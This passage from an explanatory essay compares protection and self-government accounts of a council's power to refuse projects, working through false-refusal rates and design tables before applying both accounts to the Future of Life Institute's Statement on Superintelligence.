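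The self-government account allows the refusal, but it also needs limits. Suppose the council refuses a voluntary vaccination programme that would save 1,000 lives, because most of its members dislike injections. They would be deciding for people who want the vaccine and will die without it. A defender of the account can answer that people govern themselves as equals, so no group has a right to overrule everybody else on a matter of life and death. Pettit's approach suggests letting any islanders who want the bridge challenge the refusal before a judge, because a council that can refuse anything without answering to anyone may itself dominate people.

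### Two meanings of a false refusal

On the protection account, whether a refusal was right depends on what the project would have done. On the self-government account, even refusing a harmful project goes wrong when the refusal doesn't express the informed choice of people entitled to make it, perhaps because somebody deceived or bribed them.

| What the council does | Protection account | Self-government account |
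|---|---|---|
| Refuses the safe bridge because members prefer the ferries | False refusal | Legitimate refusal |
| Refuses the safe bridge because of a forged safety report | False refusal | False refusal |
| Refuses the bacterium because members doubt the tests | Correct refusal | Legitimate refusal |
| Refuses the bacterium because a rival company bribed members | Correct refusal | False refusal |

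The difference affects any attempt to measure the council's performance. Suppose it refuses 5% of good projects, half of them through error and half because its members understood the project and didn't want it. From the same facts, a researcher who counts every refusal of a good project could report a false-refusal rate of 5%, while one who counts only the errors could report 2.5%. The second researcher would also have to count as failures any refusals of harmful projects that the council made for corrupt or mistaken reasons, which the first would record as successes.

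Even a legitimate refusal has drawbacks. The self-government account implies that the islanders may choose to live with the drawbacks of keeping their ferries, which is easier to accept when those drawbacks fall on the people who made the choice.

### Two ways to set up the council

Someone designing the council would make different choices depending on which purpose mattered more to her:

| Design question | For protection | For self-government |
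|---|---|---|
| What may the holders refuse? | Projects that could do grave or irreversible harm | Anything that shapes how people live |
| Who should hold the power? | People who have shown they can spot dangers | All citizens equally, or representatives they can remove |
| What should lead to a refusal? | Fixed triggers, such as a limit on total risk | The holders' own judgement after public debate |
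| When should somebody replace the holders? | When someone or something else catches more | When citizens want different ones |

Under the protective design, experts who trained together may miss the same dangers, and if nobody can dismiss these experts, they hold the kind of power that Hayek expected to end up in bad hands. Fixed triggers are quick and leave little room for argument, but they work only for dangers that somebody has foreseen.

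Citizens, however, may be unable to judge a bacterium, and their right to refuse is worth little if they cannot find out what they are refusing. *Democracy* (2025), a lecture handout, says that citizens can contest decisions only if they are free to get information, exchange views and associate. The AI system would supply most of the council's information, so a self-governing council would need researchers who do not depend on the system.

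Sharing the power to refuse equally matters as much as how broad that power is. In 1959, about two-thirds of the men who voted in a Swiss referendum refused to give women the vote in national elections, and women did not get it until 1971. On the protection account, that refusal was wrong only because of the harm it did. On the self-government account, it was wrong from the start because half of the adults it affected had no say.

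A country could also use both designs. An expert panel could refuse any project it found might cause an irreversible catastrophe, while a citizens' council could refuse any project at all. Neither could override the other's refusal. If the panel wrongly stopped 1% of good projects and the council stopped another 5% of the rest, the country would lose about 6% of good projects in all. For ordinary projects, a general vote could overrule the council, which would help the islanders who want the bridge. The panel's refusals would be harder to overrule, so it should have to publish its reasons, and its members should serve fixed terms.

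### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Statement on Superintelligence asks for something like this combination. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technology, published it in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that this will be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would stay in place if either were missing.

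The first condition belongs to the protection account because it concerns one narrow and extremely dangerous kind of project and relies on experts. The second looks more like self-government, since people may withhold their support for any reason. The statement's introduction also combines the two concerns, listing losses of freedom and dignity alongside possible human extinction.

The statement's signers include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people as far apart politically as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama. They would probably disagree about how to use a superintelligence, but they agreed on a prohibition. This fits the idea that people with different goals can share a veto, although the signatures don't show which of the two conditions mattered most to each signer.

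Someone who cares only about protection could support the second condition too, if the public might notice dangers that scientists miss. Suppose scientists would withhold their consensus from 80% of dangerous designs and 10% of safe ones, while the public would refuse half of the dangerous ones and 40% of the safe ones, independently of the scientists. Together they would stop 90% of the dangerous designs, but also 46% of the safe ones. Adding the public would lower expected loss if the expected harm from allowing every design were more than 3.6 times the expected benefit. Tossing a coin instead of asking the public would also lower expected loss, but only if the ratio were above 4.5. On these assumptions, most of the extra protection comes from refusing more often, and only a little comes from the public's judgement, so protection is a rather weak reason for asking the public in particular.

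The statement does not name anyone to decide when either condition has been met. A referendum could measure public support in one country, but a superintelligence would affect people everywhere, most of whom could not vote in that referendum. Scientific consensus is no easier to establish, because many of the scientists who know most about these systems work for the companies that want to build them.

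The two accounts would lead to different conclusions if scientists agreed that a superintelligence was safe but the public still did not want it. The statement would keep the prohibition in place. On the self-government account, the public would be within its rights. On the protection account, keeping the prohibition would be a false refusal, possibly one that gave up greater benefits than any other in history, unless the public had noticed something the scientists had missed.
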